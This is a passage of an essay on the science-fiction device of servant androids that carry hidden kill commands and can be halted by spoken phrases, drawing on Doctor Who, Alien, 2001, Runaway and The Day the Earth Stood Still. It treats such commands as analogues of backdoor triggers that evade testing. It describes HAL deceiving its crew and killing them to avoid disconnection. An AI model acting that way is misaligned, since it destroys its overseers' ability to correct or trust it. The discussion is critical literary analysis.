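# Android servants with hidden kill commands, and the spoken phrase that stops them

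## What counts as a hidden kill command with a spoken stop

In a recurring science fiction plot, a trusted robot servant carries a secret order to kill. The servant is usually an android, a robot built to look and act human, and it guides, nurses or keeps company with people who don't know about the order. A trigger, which can be a word, an event or a condition, activates the order. Someone in danger then tries to stop the android by speaking a password, a protocol number or a phrase that it is supposed to obey. Both the hidden order and the stop have counterparts outside fiction. Security researchers look for backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a computer system that appear only when a particular trigger is present, and much factory machinery has an emergency stop.

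### The Heavenly Host

"Voyage of the Damned" is the 2007 Christmas special of *Doctor Who*, the BBC series about an alien time traveller called the Doctor. Russell T Davies wrote it, and it drew 13.31 million viewers, according to the fan site Doctor Who TV. It is set on a spaceship replica of the Titanic, which has brought tourists from the planet Sto to see Christmas on Earth. The ship's robot stewards are the Heavenly Host, metal angels that answer passengers' questions in a monotone and begin their replies with "information".

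The early signs of danger look like poor maintenance. In Tardis Wiki's *Voyage of the Damned (TV story)*, the Doctor asks a Host about the company that runs the ship, and the machine throws sparks and gets stuck repeating the name "Max". The crew apologise, wheel it away and mention other recent complaints. The chief steward knows of a Host that almost broke a woman's neck. Nobody sees these faults as a warning, because faulty robots are an ordinary nuisance and the staff have a routine for dealing with them.

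Captain Hardaker, who is dying and has taken a bribe to provide for his family, then leaves the ship without shields in the path of a meteor shower. Shortly before the impact, Rickston Slade, a businessman on board, asks a Host about the shielding, and it replies, "Information: You are all going to die" (quoted in Slant Magazine). Three meteors hit the ship. Midshipman Frame, wounded on the bridge, finds survivors in one of the kitchens and then hears over the intercom as three Hosts kill them with their spinning halos. He warns the Doctor, but Morvin and Foon Van Hoff, a couple in the Doctor's party, have just repaired a broken Host, hoping it can give them information, and it grabs Morvin by the throat.

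From here the Doctor interrupts the machines by voice three times, and the words have a different effect each time. The three occasions are worth distinguishing, though TV Tropes' *Tenth Doctor Era* combines them into a single discovery.

The party is squeezing through a gap in the wreckage, with the Host close behind, when the Doctor calls an "information override" and asks where its orders come from. The Host answers that they come from Deck 31. Mr Copper, the ship's guide, then lets go of the debris he has been holding up, which crushes the Host's head.

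More Hosts catch the party on a narrow bridge above the engines, where Morvin has just fallen to his death. Bannakaffalatta, a passenger who is secretly part machine, releases an electromagnetic pulse that disables the Hosts but uses up the power keeping him alive. One Host recovers. The Doctor doesn't know the code that will stop it, so he guesses aloud. A FunTrivia quiz, which is a weak source, includes a question about which protocol number he did *not* try, which suggests that he tried several before Security Protocol One worked. The Host tells him that it and the others have orders to kill the survivors, and gives the reason as "Information: no witnesses." It then says he has used his three questions and resumes the attack. Foon throws a rope around it and jumps, pulling it down with her.

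Hosts corner the Doctor again in a kitchen as he heads to Deck 31. He now knows the protocol, though according to TV Tropes he wastes two of his three questions. He uses the last to argue that the order doesn't apply to him, because it covers passengers and crew and he is a stowaway. Stowaways, he says, must be arrested and taken to the nearest figure of authority, who must be on Deck 31. He finishes, "Final question: am I right?" The Host replies that he is, and they escort him there.

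The figure of authority is Max Capricorn, owner of the cruise line, who survives as a head on a wheeled life-support machine. According to Tardis Wiki's *Max Capricorn*, the business failed after he had run it for 176 years, and the board voted him out. He plans to crash the ship into Earth to ruin the company and its directors, while he survives in an indestructible chamber. Anyone who escaped the wreck could spoil that plan, so he gave the Host the order to kill. Astrid Peth, a waitress, drives him over a ledge with a forklift truck and falls with him. The Host then turn to the next highest authority on board, the Doctor, and two of them fly him up to the bridge in time to save the ship.

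Tardis Wiki's *Heavenly Host* describes Security Protocol One as a temporary override. Whoever invokes it may ask three questions, and the Host answers them before returning to its current command. The protocol pauses the kill order briefly but leaves it in place. The stowaway argument also leaves it in place, since it shows only that the order never applied to the Doctor. Rubble, a pulse and a rope disable individual machines, but the killing stops for good only when the man giving the orders dies.

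Accounts disagree about what Capricorn did to the robots. TV Tropes says he reprogrammed or hacked them. Doctor Who News' *Host*, which takes its text from a fan encyclopedia, says the Host did whatever their master authority ordered, including murder, because they had no autonomy to do otherwise. The ending fits the second account better, because the Host became the Doctor's porters within minutes of Capricorn's death, which would be unlikely if he had rewritten them as killers. He may still have tampered with them (a Host does break down over his name), but perhaps only to put himself at the top of the chain of command without telling anyone. On that reading, the Host did not malfunction. In *The Monster Vault*, a later *Doctor Who* book, historians of the future list the Host among the incidents that gave electronic robots a reputation for being dangerously unreliable. This is nearly backwards,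 because the Host reliably obeyed their master authority and the passengers were mistaken about who that was.

### Four parts

The episode suggests a four-part test: the machine is a servant, someone has hidden a kill command in it, something triggers that command, and words are supposed to stop it. Each part needs a slightly more precise definition before the test can distinguish one story from another.

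A servant android is one whose accepted role is to work for, care for or accompany people. This excludes soldiers, guards and executioners, because people already expect them to be able to kill. The Host look more like statues than people, but they have faces, hands and voices, and everyone on board treats them as staff.

A kill command counts as hidden if it is concealed from the people the machine serves. Somebody must know about it, because somebody gave the order. Two similar cases are often mistaken for this one. A robot that kills through a fault doesn't qualify because it has no order to hide, and neither does a robot that decides for itself to turn on its owners, since nobody gave it the command, even if it hides its decision. The Host clearly qualify, because Capricorn knows about the command and the chefs in the kitchen do not. The hidden element may also be a capacity, such as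 a weapon or a disabled safeguard, that has no effect until someone gives an unexpected order.

"Voyage of the Damned" is vaguest about the trigger. No account of the episode identifies a code word or a signal. The Host that answers Slade already has some information about what is coming, yet the massacre begins only after the meteors strike. Either the wreck triggers the order or Capricorn issues it from Deck 31 once the ship is crippled. Both would count, because the test requires only that something turns a machine that has been serving people into one that kills them. Without that change, the story has no period of trust, and nobody would have hired the robot.

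The most important qualification is that the stop phrase is "supposed to" work. Someone in the story must have a reason to expect that saying it will halt the machine or cancel its order, but a phrase that fails still counts. Begging for mercy is not a stop phrase, but the Doctor's guesses at numbers on the bridge qualify because the Host have a protocol that gives certain words priority. An instruction that takes precedence over whatever the machine is doing or has been told is called an override. Security Protocol One is a weak override that gets the speaker only three answers.

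Three famous film machines do not meet the full definition. Gort, the giant robot in *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), halts at a spoken phrase, but it is a guardian rather than a servant, and it destroys weapons in front of soldiers, so its abilities are not hidden. Ash, the science officer in *Alien* (1979) whom the crew believe to be human, follows a secret company order that treats them as expendable, but no spoken phrase stops him. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has no human body and no planted order to kill, and the last astronaut shuts it down by hand.

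Near misses like these are still useful, because a film with only a stop phrase or only a secret order makes it easier to see how the phrase or the secrecy works.

### "Kill" in two senses, and what fans call the device

In these stories, a kill command tells a machine to kill a person, while a kill switch shuts the machine down. The terms are similar enough that a robot's "kill code" can mean either its order to murder or the password that would prevent the murder. A programmer may also take "kill command" to mean an order to shut the machine down, because "kill" on Unix-like operating systems is a standard command that sends a signal to a running program, usually to make it quit. "Hidden lethal command" is clumsier but less ambiguous.

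On the Titanic, Capricorn controls the kill command, and the passengers have no kill switch for the Host. The nearest thing they have is the pulse unit they take from Bannakaffalatta's body and carry as a weapon. Capricorn does have a kill switch for the ship. He can cut the engines from Deck 31, and when he does, the Titanic starts to fall towards Earth.

"Disengage protocol" is a descriptive label for the whole plot device, from the hidden order to the spoken attempt to stop it. It does not appear to be an established term among critics or fans. People who write about "Voyage of the Damned" use "override", "Security Protocol One" or, on TV Tropes, "protocol loophole".

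Fans do have established names for some related ideas. "Restraining bolt" comes from *Star Wars* (1977), where traders attach a small device to the outside of a droid to control it, and the term has spread to anything that restrains a dangerous character. A "morality chip" is a component that makes a robot behave well, and the robot usually turns vicious when someone removes or breaks it. An "override command" is a code or phrase that takes priority over all other instructions. It is the closest of the three to the stop phrase, but a villain can use it as easily as a victim can.

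A morality chip restrains a machine that is dangerous by default, while a hidden kill command adds danger to a machine that otherwise serves. A broken chip and a secret order can produce the same scene, an android with its hands around a passenger's neck. The characters need to know which they are facing, because repairing the chip would fix the first android but do nothing for a Host, which is already in working order.

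### The golem, the robot and the Three Laws

The idea that a word can switch off an artificial servant is much older than electronics. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life to work for him. In one well-known version, the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", is written on its forehead, and the maker stops it by rubbing out the first letter, which leaves *met*, "dead". Jacob Grimm printed a version in 1808 in which the golem grows taller every day, until its master can no longer reach the word. He orders it to bend down and pull off his boots, then wipes away the letter, which stops the golem, but the falling clay kills him. The golem has no hidden kill command, and its stop word is written, so someone has to get close enough to alter it. A spoken stop works from a distance, but anyone within earshot can try it.

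Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) supplied the word "robot", from the Czech *robota* (forced labour), and the plot in which the workers rise. A firm called Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial people and sells them as cheap labour. The robots revolt and exterminate mankind, sparing one man because he works with his hands as they do. Of the four parts, only the servant is fully present in the play. The robots themselves issue the order to kill, in a printed manifesto, and nobody has a word that stops them. The owners' last bargaining chip is the secret recipe for making new robots, but a member of their household has already burnt it.

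Isaac Asimov wrote against that plot because he was tired of robots that destroyed their makers. He reasoned that engineers would build safeguards into such machines, as they do with any dangerous tool. His story "Runaround" (1942) sets out the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, so far as the other two laws permit. Obedience ranks below human safety, so the robot cannot carry out an order to kill, whoever gives it and however secretly.

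The Laws are also public. In Asimov's stories the manufacturer relies on them to reassure a nervous population, and everybody who deals with a robot knows roughly what it cannot do. Later writers therefore had definite rules to alter. They could remove the first law, keep it but hide an exception, or rank obedience above human life, which is how the Host operate. Asimov altered the first law himself in "Little Lost Robot" (1947). A government research base has secretly obtained robots that are forbidden to harm people but no longer compelled to prevent harm, because ordinary robots kept dragging the staff away from radiation that was harmless in small doses. An irritated researcher tells one of the altered robots to go and lose itself, and it obeys by hiding among sixty-two robots that have the full first law but look identical to it, so the staff cannot pick it out by sight.

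## The hidden lethal command

Unlike the passengers on the Titanic, the staff in "Little Lost Robot" know that one of their robots is dangerous and only have to find it. A hidden lethal command works because nobody is looking for one. When the machine kills, the people around it usually assume that it has broken down or turned against them. Either mistake leads them to pursue the machine, leaving the person who gave the order free to give another.

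### Malfunction, rebellion and obedience

A malfunctioning machine does something nobody wanted. Early in Michael Crichton's film *Runaway* (1984), a farm robot is loose in a field, and two police officers have to jump on top of it while amused farmers look on. Nobody benefits from the malfunction, and a repair is enough to fix it.

A machine that rebels works properly but has come to want something its owners never intended. The replicants in *Blade Runner* (1982) are artificial people built by the Tyrell Corporation to live four years. According to Filmsite's *A Complete Illustrated History of Robots in the Movies 1979 to 1983*, they escape from enslavement off Earth and come to Los Angeles to find their creator and extend their lives. No human sent them. Repair would not stop them because they are not broken, so their owners would have to bargain with them or hunt them down, and in the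 film the police hunt them.

A machine under a hidden command does what someone secretly arranged. It has not failed or changed its aims, and it may have been ready to carry out the command throughout its service. To stop it for good, someone has to find and cancel the command, or deal with whoever gave it.

The machine's behaviour rarely shows whether anyone intended the killing. In these stories the proof is usually something like a line of text on a computer screen, a burnt chip or a recording from a front door.

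In some films, a robot starts as a person's instrument and then rebels. In *Saturn 3* (1980), a disturbed pilot called Benson controls a robot, Hector, through a jack in the back of his neck and uses it to pursue a woman on a remote research station. Hector later kills Benson and wears his face. Filmsite quotes the robot's best-known line, "I am not malfunctioning. You are."

### The employer's order

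Ash, the science officer of the commercial spaceship *Nostromo* in *Alien* (1979), is an android. The rest of the crew believe he is a quiet man who is strict about company rules. The company put him aboard in place of the regular science officer two days before the ship left port, and gave him Special Order 937. The order requires him to bring back an alien organism for the company's weapons division, and it classes the crew as expendable.

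The mission begins when the ship picks up a signal from a nearby world, but Ash doesn't attack anyone until Ripley, by then the senior surviving officer, retrieves the order from the ship's computer. He tries to choke her with a rolled-up magazine. Parker, one of the engineers, knocks his head off with a canister, and the crew see that he is an android. When they reconnect the head to question it, it confirms the order and tells them, "you have my sympathies."

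Special Order 937 does not actually instruct Ash to kill anybody. The film scholar Kristin Thompson makes this point and suggests that he got his method from watching the alien, which attacks by forcing itself down a victim's throat. The order only says what matters more than the crew. That is enough, because anyone who gets in the way of a higher priority becomes an obstacle. It is also a more plausible thing for a company to put in writing than "murder the crew", and nobody at head office has to decide who dies. (The manufacturer in *RoboCop* (1987) hides a classified directive in its robot policeman for a different purpose, to protect its own executives.)

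Dan O'Bannon's original script had no android and no Special Order 937, according to No Film School. Walter Hill and David Giler added both when they rewrote it. O'Bannon thought Ash, the android, was unnecessary, and in a sense he was right, since the monster is just as deadly without Ash. But the order means the crew's employer had weighed their lives against a specimen before they woke up, where otherwise they would simply have been unlucky.

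### The saboteur

Robots are everywhere in the near future of *Runaway*, and they break down so often that the police have a low-status squad for dangerous ones. When a household robot kills members of the Johnson family and holds a baby captive in the house, everyone first assumes it is another "runaway", though much worse than usual. Sergeant Jack Ramsay goes in to get the baby. A television cameraman follows him, and the robot shoots the cameraman dead.

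The police recover a strange chip from the robot, and it bursts into flames when they try to examine it. According to TV Tropes' *Runaway*, the officers recognise the self-destruct device as an "arson special", a way of destroying evidence, and conclude that somebody planned the killings. A camera at the front door had recorded Charles Luther, a former defence researcher, who came to the house pretending to be from "Acme Robot Repairs" and fitted the chip. He erased the recording afterwards, but enough survived to show his face.

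Luther's chip overrides a robot's safety features and directs it to attack people. No trigger word seems to be involved, and the false repair turns the servant into a weapon. Luther had developed the chip with two engineers, one of whom owned the robot he tampered with. He also had templates for making more, which he hoped to sell to the Mafia, terrorists or foreign agents. Contributors to TV Tropes point out that no machine in the film thinks for itself, and that each robot either follows its programming or goes wrong because someone neglected it. Ramsay's difficulty is that, after years of neglected machines, everyone expects an accident.

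In *Star Trek: Picard* (2020), Starfleet, the exploration and defence service of the United Federation of Planets, uses humanlike synthetic workers at its shipyards on Mars. Their human colleagues find them slightly creepy and joke at their expense, but nobody is afraid of them. In 2385, a worker known as F8 stops and its eyes change. It lowers the planet's defences, kills the people in the room, and then destroys itself. The other synthetics attack too. More than 90,000 people die, and the Federation bans synthetic life. The wrong explanation for the attack lasts for fourteen years.

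The series does not show what signal F8 received. Jean-Luc Picard, a retired admiral, and his crew uncover the plot by combining what each of them knows about Commodore Oh, the head of Starfleet's security service. She is an agent of a secret Romulan order whose members believe that advanced artificial minds will lead to the destruction of all organic life. The order arranged the massacre so that the Federation would outlaw such minds. The massacre also destroyed a fleet that Starfleet was building to rescue Romulans from an exploding star, so the conspirators sacrificed many of their own people.

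Luther needed the police to mistake a murder for an accident so that he could get away with it. Oh's goal was to mislead the public into believing that synthetics were dangerous by nature, and every politician who voted for the ban on that basis was helping her.

### A secret kept from the machine

Ash knows about his order and lies about it, but Mother, an android in the series *Raised by Wolves* (2020), isn't aware of having anything to hide. She and another android, Father, are raising human children on the planet Kepler-22b after a war between atheists and the Mithraic, a religious order, ruined Earth. Both she and the children see her as a parent.

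When Mithraic travellers reach the planet, a small party tries to take Campion, the only child still alive. The threat triggers Mother, who turns out to be a Necromancer, a Mithraic weapon that can kill with its scream. She kills the party, flies up to their ship and brings it down, and takes several children home with her. She later recovers lost memories and learns that an atheist programmer captured her during the war, reprogrammed her as a caregiver and sent her away with the embryos.

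Mother was a weapon before the programmer made her a nursemaid, rather than a harmless nursemaid given a hidden order to kill. His purpose was kind, and her lethal capacity may even have seemed useful to him, since the children would need protecting. But he left both the children and Mother ignorant of what she could do. A good interrogator who might have caught Ash would have cleared Mother, because she would have sincerely denied being a weapon.

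### HAL's secret instructions

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has secret orders, but none to kill. It knows that the real purpose of the mission to Jupiter concerns evidence of alien intelligence, and it has instructions not to tell Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, the two astronauts awake on the voyage. They regard HAL as a reliable colleague.

HAL reports a fault in the ship's antenna unit, but the astronauts can't find one. They shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree that they may have to disconnect HAL. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole outside the ship, locks Bowman out and cuts off life support to the hibernating crew members. Bowman forces his way back in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by removing its memory modules one by one. A recorded message then plays, and he learns from it what the mission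 was for.

Stanley Kubrick's film leaves HAL's motives unclear, but Arthur C. Clarke explains them in the novel he wrote alongside it. HAL had a general duty to relay information accurately, but its special orders required it to withhold the truth from the two men it talked to every day. If the crew were dead, HAL would have nobody to deceive and could obey all its instructions. In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer traces the breakdown to this contradiction. Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, is responsible for the secret orders in that novel, but in the 1984 film version the White House gave them without his knowledge.

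HAL therefore falls between the categories. It breaks down because of an instruction, not a faulty part, and it turns on the crew to complete its mission. Floyd, or the White House, hid an order that looked harmless, and HAL worked out a lethal one from it. In one respect this is more disturbing than a planted kill command, because a search through everything HAL had been told would not have found the word "kill".

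In an early draft of 2001: A Space Odyssey, the computer was a roughly human-shaped robot called Socrates. When its designer asked it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men, Socrates refused and cited the first of Asimov's Three Laws. In the finished film, HAL shuts off its hibernating crew's life support without being asked. IBM, which had helped with the production, took the incident to be a breakdown. It did not object to its name appearing as long as the film-makers made it clear that any "equipment failure" did not involve IBM products.

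### When the trigger is the weather

In Alfred Bester's story "Fondly Fahrenheit", which *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* published in August 1954, the trigger appears to be hot weather. James Vandaleur, the spoiled son of a rich man who died ruined, has inherited only an expensive android that can do almost any job, and he lives by hiring it out. The android works well until the temperature rises above a certain point, when it becomes violent. Personal Anthology's *'Fondly Fahrenheit' by Alfred Bester* gives that point as 92.9 degrees Fahrenheit.

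The story opens with a search party finding a murdered girl on a farming planet. The blood at the scene has not clotted, so it must be an android's. The searchers know that Vandaleur owns one but still resist the conclusion. "Androids can't kill. They're made that way," one of them insists in a passage quoted in *Alfred Bester, "Fondly Fahrenheit"* (2008), a blog essay on the story. Another character later repeats that every manufacturer guarantees it. The essay suggests that Asimov's laws may have influenced the story. The parallel is close, although Bester's characters treat the safeguard as a reason to doubt the blood evidence instead of asking how it failed, as an engineer in an Asimov story would.

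Nobody ordered the android to kill, so strictly speaking it is malfunctioning. But Vandaleur knows what it has done. He flees with it from planet to planet and keeps hiring it out under false names, because he has no skills and no other income. One client, Dallas Brady, puts it to work in a hot workshop, where it begins to sing and pours molten metal over her. For her, this is much like a hidden command, because the machine came with a lethal condition that its owner knew about and concealed. *But I Don't Know Which of Us He Is These Days* (2024) quotes the android telling Vandaleur, "Sometimes it is a good thing to be property," which shows that it understands why he won't get rid of it.

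Two characters, Jed and Wanda, suspect they have found the killer. Jed wonders about calling the police, but Wanda would rather "run a series of controlled tests" for the paper they are writing. Such tests could show that heat sets the android off, but they would have given false comfort, because the killings continue in the cold after the android is destroyed in a chase and Vandaleur buys a cheaper one. Editor Eric's *Fondly Fahrenheit* reproduces the story's last line, in which the thermometer reads 10 degrees.

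By then it is unclear who has been infecting whom. Bester switches between "I", "he" and "we", sometimes within a sentence, so the reader loses track of whether the man or the machine is speaking. *Casual Shorts & the ISFdb Top Short Fiction #18* (2023) treats the android as an extension of its owner and places the horror more in Vandaleur's mind than in the machine. A reader who commented on the 2008 essay thought the madness started in the android and passed to Vandaleur. If the first reading is right, the heat was only the condition under which the cause showed itself, and keeping the android in a cool room would not have addressed that cause.

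Bester adapted the story for television as *Murder and the Android*, which NBC broadcast in autumn 1959. IMDb gives the date as 18 October, but a newspaper listing gives 8 November. A viewer's review on IMDb describes a society that depends on android slaves, who look so human that they have an "A" branded on their foreheads. Rip Torn plays one who becomes aware of his position, breaks down and turns violent. If the description is accurate, the adaptation made the android's violence less a malfunction and more a rebellion.

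### The spoken trigger and the conditioned assassin

The spoken trigger draws heavily on stories about human beings. Fiction already had killers who acted in a trance, such as the sleepwalker who murders for his master in the German silent film *The Cabinet of Dr. Caligari* (1920). The Korean War made the idea seem topical. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, and Americans were soon reading about prisoners of war who made false confessions for their captors, and about the twenty-one American prisoners who refused to come home in 1953.

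Richard Condon's novel *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959) and John Frankenheimer's film of it (1962) turn that fear into a plot. Raymond Shaw, an American sergeant, returns from Korea with the Medal of Honor for saving his patrol. In reality, Communist scientists captured the patrol, conditioned the men to remember a rescue that never took place, and made Shaw an assassin. When someone suggests that he pass the time with a game of solitaire, he plays until the queen of diamonds turns up, obeys the next instruction he hears, and afterwards remembers nothing. His American controller is his mother, who wants him to shoot a presidential nominee so that her husband can take the nominee's place.

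A secret phrase has to be ordinary enough for a controller to use in public, so anyone else may use it by accident. The film plays this obvious weakness as a dark joke. Shaw is sitting in a bar with a pack of cards when the bartender, telling other customers a story, happens to use the phrase about solitaire. The bartender then says "go jump in the lake", and Shaw goes to Central Park and jumps in.

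Major Bennett Marco, who served with Shaw, uncovers the plot because he has recurring nightmares about the conditioning. He learns that another survivor has the same nightmares and recognises the same faces. He later shows Shaw a pack made up only of queens of diamonds and tells him the controllers no longer have power over him. At the political convention, Shaw shoots his stepfather, his mother and then himself.

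Shaw has most of what a later writer would need for a killer android: a trusted position, a clean record and a commonplace phrase that puts someone else in control of him. But his conditioning has to overcome a conscience, and the audience pities him for it. Audiences also pity Mother in *Raised by Wolves* because she, like Shaw, finds out that other people made her into a weapon. They don't pity Ash, who has no conscience to overcome.

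Philip K. Dick put a spoken trigger inside a robot in "Impostor" (1953), before Condon used the device, so robot stories did not simply borrow it from him. In Dick's story, security officers accuse a weapons scientist, Spence Olham, of being an enemy robot carrying a bomb that a particular phrase will set off. He is sure they are wrong and spends the story trying to prove it. At the end he finds the real Olham's body, begins to say aloud what that must mean, and explodes. Stories about conditioned humans and unwitting robots came out of the same Cold War worry that an enemy could look like a colleague and believe himself to be one. In the film *Telefon* (1977), the sleeper agents are human again, and a few lines of Robert Frost over the telephone activate them.

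### "It has served well, so it is safe"

People trust the machines in these stories for a sensible reason. The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine has worked among us for a long time without hurting anyone.
2. The way it has behaved so far is a good guide to how it will behave in future.
3. So it is safe to go on working with it.

The first premise is usually true. On Mars, for example, the synthetics had been harmless. Vandaleur's clients are the exception, since he has hidden the android's record from them, and a background check would have saved Dallas Brady. The second premise fails because all the good behaviour comes from a period when the trigger was absent, which can't show what the machine will do once the trigger appears.

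Bertrand Russell described a similar case in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), in which a chicken expects food from the man who has fed it every day, but he wrings its neck instead. The chicken was misled by bad luck, whereas whoever planted the hidden command deliberately chose a trigger that would not come up in normal service so that the android's record would stay clean.

A good record is still useful evidence against other dangers. If machines of a certain type break down at random, ten quiet years are decent evidence that breakdowns are rare, because a faulty machine would probably have shown its fault by now. But until the trigger occurs, a machine with a perfectly hidden command behaves exactly like a machine without one. Each additional day of good service is therefore equally likely in either case and doesn't change the odds that the machine has a hidden command. Testing could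 reveal the command only if the tester happened to hit on the trigger, which is usually unlikely.

An excellent record can even be part of the plan. The Communists gave Shaw a heroic past because people don't suspect a hero. The company needed Ash to be competent, since a careless science officer might have been replaced before the ship reached the signal.

Few hidden commands in fiction are perfectly hidden, and *Alien* is full of clues to the one given to Ash, the android. When Parker objects that a rescue is not in the crew's contract, Ash tells him that it is. StudioBinder singles out this exchange as an early sign of the company's hold over the crew. When Ripley refuses to let an infected man back on board because of the risk of contamination, Ash ignores her and opens the door, as Ferdy on Films' *Alien (1979)* recounts. He claims that he can't decipher the alien signal, but Ripley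 then works out that it is probably a warning. He won't freeze the infected man, though Parker keeps urging him to, and when the creature bursts out, he tells the others not to touch it. All of these choices help the organism, and a careful observer could have noticed the pattern without guessing that Ash was a machine.

Other stories give almost as much warning. The men of Shaw's patrol disliked him, yet they all praise him in the same glowing sentence. The Host on the Titanic gets stuck on the name of the man controlling it. On this view, the second premise fails only for people who use a crude test of good behaviour, such as "it hasn't hurt anyone". A better test is "it has never favoured anyone's interests over ours", which Ash would have failed within a day of the landing.

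The reply is right about Ash, but it makes the job look easier than it is. A film-maker shows an odd detail because it will matter later, so a viewer can assume that every oddity means something, but a crew can't. Ash might have opened the door out of compassion, and Ripley's colleagues would have had reason to be grateful to him. The Titanic's staff also had an ordinary explanation for the Host's faults.

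Noticing the clue may not be enough, either. Bowman and Poole did everything the reply recommends. They saw that HAL had made a mistake, checked the part, took advice from Earth and discussed disconnecting HAL where they thought they had privacy. Disconnection was the right remedy, but because they took HAL for a faulty computer, it did not occur to them that it might have something to hide, or that it would kill them to finish the mission.

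The most reliable clues in these stories are about who had access to the machine. The company replaced the *Nostromo*'s science officer two days before departure, and the crew knew of no explanation. Somebody came to the Johnsons' door to repair their robot and then wiped the recording. Neither clue depends on how well the machine had been working, and the crew or the family could have asked about it before anyone was hurt.

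## The spoken stop phrase and how it fails

People who miss the clues, or notice them too late, may still be able to stop the machine by speaking to it. The best-known stop phrase in film is "Klaatu barada nikto", from Robert Wise's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951). Gort, the robot it stops, is a guardian whose power is no secret, so the film has only part of the plot device. But it does show who teaches the phrase, who learns it, what it prevents and what it comes too late to prevent.

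### Helen Benson and Gort

Klaatu, an envoy from other planets, lands his ship in Washington. A nervous soldier shoots and wounds him as he holds out a gift. The robot Gort then appears and melts the soldiers' rifles, guns and tanks with a beam from behind its visor, until Klaatu orders it to stop. Movie Mistakes' *The Day the Earth Stood Still* spells his words as "Gort! Deglet ovrosco."

Klaatu slips out of hospital and takes a room in a boarding house, where he gets to know Helen Benson, a war widow, and her son Bobby. In an essay on the film for the website Centauri Dreams, Larry Klaes writes that when Klaatu returns to the ship one night, he flashes a coded signal onto Gort's faceplate with Bobby's Boy Scout flashlight. Gort knocks out the two guards, and the order "Gort! Berenga!" opens the ship. So Gort already takes commands from Klaatu by light and by voice.

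With the Army closing in, Klaatu shares a taxi with Helen and tells her he is worried about what Gort might do if anything happened to him. She doesn't see what a robot could do without him, and he says it could destroy the Earth. He teaches her the three words, has her repeat them and tells her she must remember them. Soldiers stop the taxi and shoot him as he runs, and he sends her to Gort with the message.

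Gort has already killed by the time Helen says the stop phrase. After Klaatu's death, it breaks out of the block of plastic the Army had sealed it in and disintegrates the two soldiers on guard. Earlier it had destroyed weapons but spared the people holding them. TV Tropes points out this change and adds that Gort nearly fires on Helen too. She backs away and falls, and its visor is already open when she says the phrase.

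When Helen Benson says the phrase, Gort closes its visor but does not shut down. It carries her into the ship, then retrieves Klaatu's body and brings him back to life.

### Three words without a translation

The film never translates the phrase, and neither Edmund North, who wrote the screenplay, nor the studio ever released an official translation. Wise remembered North saying that he had made up the words because they sounded good. The film historian Steven Jay Rubin remembered asking North for a direct translation and being told that it meant there was hope for Earth if the scientists could be reached, though North may have been humouring him.

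Other people have supplied their own translations of the phrase. In 1978 Tauna Le Marbe, the "Alien Linguistics Editor" of the magazine *Fantastic Films*, worked through Klaatu's language and arrived at "I die, repair me, do not retaliate." A reviewer in Scientific American offers a joke version in which Klaatu asks Gort to spare the Earth for now and come and collect him. Both translations fit what Gort does next, probably because the translators already knew the plot.

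The phrase seems more likely to be a message from Klaatu that Helen merely delivers than a password that halts Gort no matter who says it. It contains Klaatu's name, like a signature, and he uses different words when he halts Gort himself. Gort also responds to the phrase by going on an errand, which makes more sense if it is a message.

On either reading, Gort obeys a stranger. Helen is human, and humans have just killed Klaatu, yet Gort does nothing on screen to check that Klaatu sent her. The taxi driver could also have stopped Gort if he had overheard the phrase.

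The philosopher Aeon Skoble, in "Technology and Ethics in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*" (2007), speculates that the phrase is part of a fail-safe for diplomatic missions, which deactivates Gort's deadly force if something triggers it undesirably. This would explain why Klaatu's people invented one. An envoy who lands a flying saucer among frightened people is quite likely to be shot at by mistake, and his superiors might not want Gort to destroy the planet because one soldier panicked.

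Engineers usually call a system "fail-safe" only if it goes into a safe state when part of it breaks. A train's air brakes are the standard example. Pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train. Klaatu's death, by contrast, puts Gort into its most dangerous state. To bring it out, Helen has to travel across Washington and say three foreign words correctly, and the design has no other safeguard if she forgets one.

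The phrase also leaves Gort's main power intact. In the closing speech, which IMDb reproduces, Klaatu says that his people have given robots like Gort absolute power over them in matters of aggression, and that this power "cannot be revoked". *The Day The Earth Stood Still (1951)* (2018), a roboticist's essay from Robotics Through Science Fiction, says that humans cannot override Gort and that Gort is really Klaatu's master. But Helen has just overridden it, and Klaatu ends the speech by giving it an order, "Gort, berenga." The scenes fit together better if the phrase calls off one reprisal and leaves the robots' standing authority in place, since Klaatu is still threatening to have the Earth burnt to a cinder as he says goodbye.

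### The remake and the original story

The 2008 remake includes the phrase only because Keanu Reeves, who plays Klaatu, insisted on it. Klaatu says it near the beginning to shut Gort down, and again at the end, so distorted that it is hard to make out, when he stops the destruction of the Earth. No human learns it. RetroZap's *The Day The Earth Stood Still (2008)* recounts the military's failed attempt to destroy the robot, after which people can only try to change Klaatu's mind. Helen, a scientist, has to plead with him, whereas the 1951 film gives a secretary from the Department of Commerce the words that can save the planet.

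*Farewell to the Master* (1940), the Harry Bates story behind both films, has no stop phrase. Its robot is called Gnut. A deranged man kills Klaatu moments after he first steps out of his ship, and Gnut then stands motionless for three months while the Smithsonian builds a new wing around it. Scientists try to disable it with electric currents, heat, acids and rays. It moves about at night, although a recorded lecture assures visitors that it cannot still work. When the authorities encase it in clear plastic, it heats itself red-hot and melts its way out.

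The closest thing to a stop phrase in the story is a plea. Cliff Sutherland, a news photographer hiding in the museum, finds Gnut standing over him and begs the robot not to hurt him. Gnut turns away, but Cliff can't tell whether it understood or even heard him. The only sounds in the story that work like a command are the ones Gnut makes to open the ship. On the last page, Cliff asks Gnut to tell its master that Klaatu's death was an accident, and Gnut replies, "You misunderstand," and then, "I am the master."

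North therefore had to add the phrase, and to do so he had to change who was in charge, because a stop phrase makes sense only if the machine answers to somebody. Even if Cliff had learned Gnut's language, he could only have asked Gnut to stop.

### What a stop phrase needs

Helen's scene shows how much has to go right. At least five things must be true:

1. Somebody close enough to the machine knows the phrase.
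2. The machine hears it before the harm is done.
3. The machine accepts that speaker.
4. The machine does what the phrase tells it to do.
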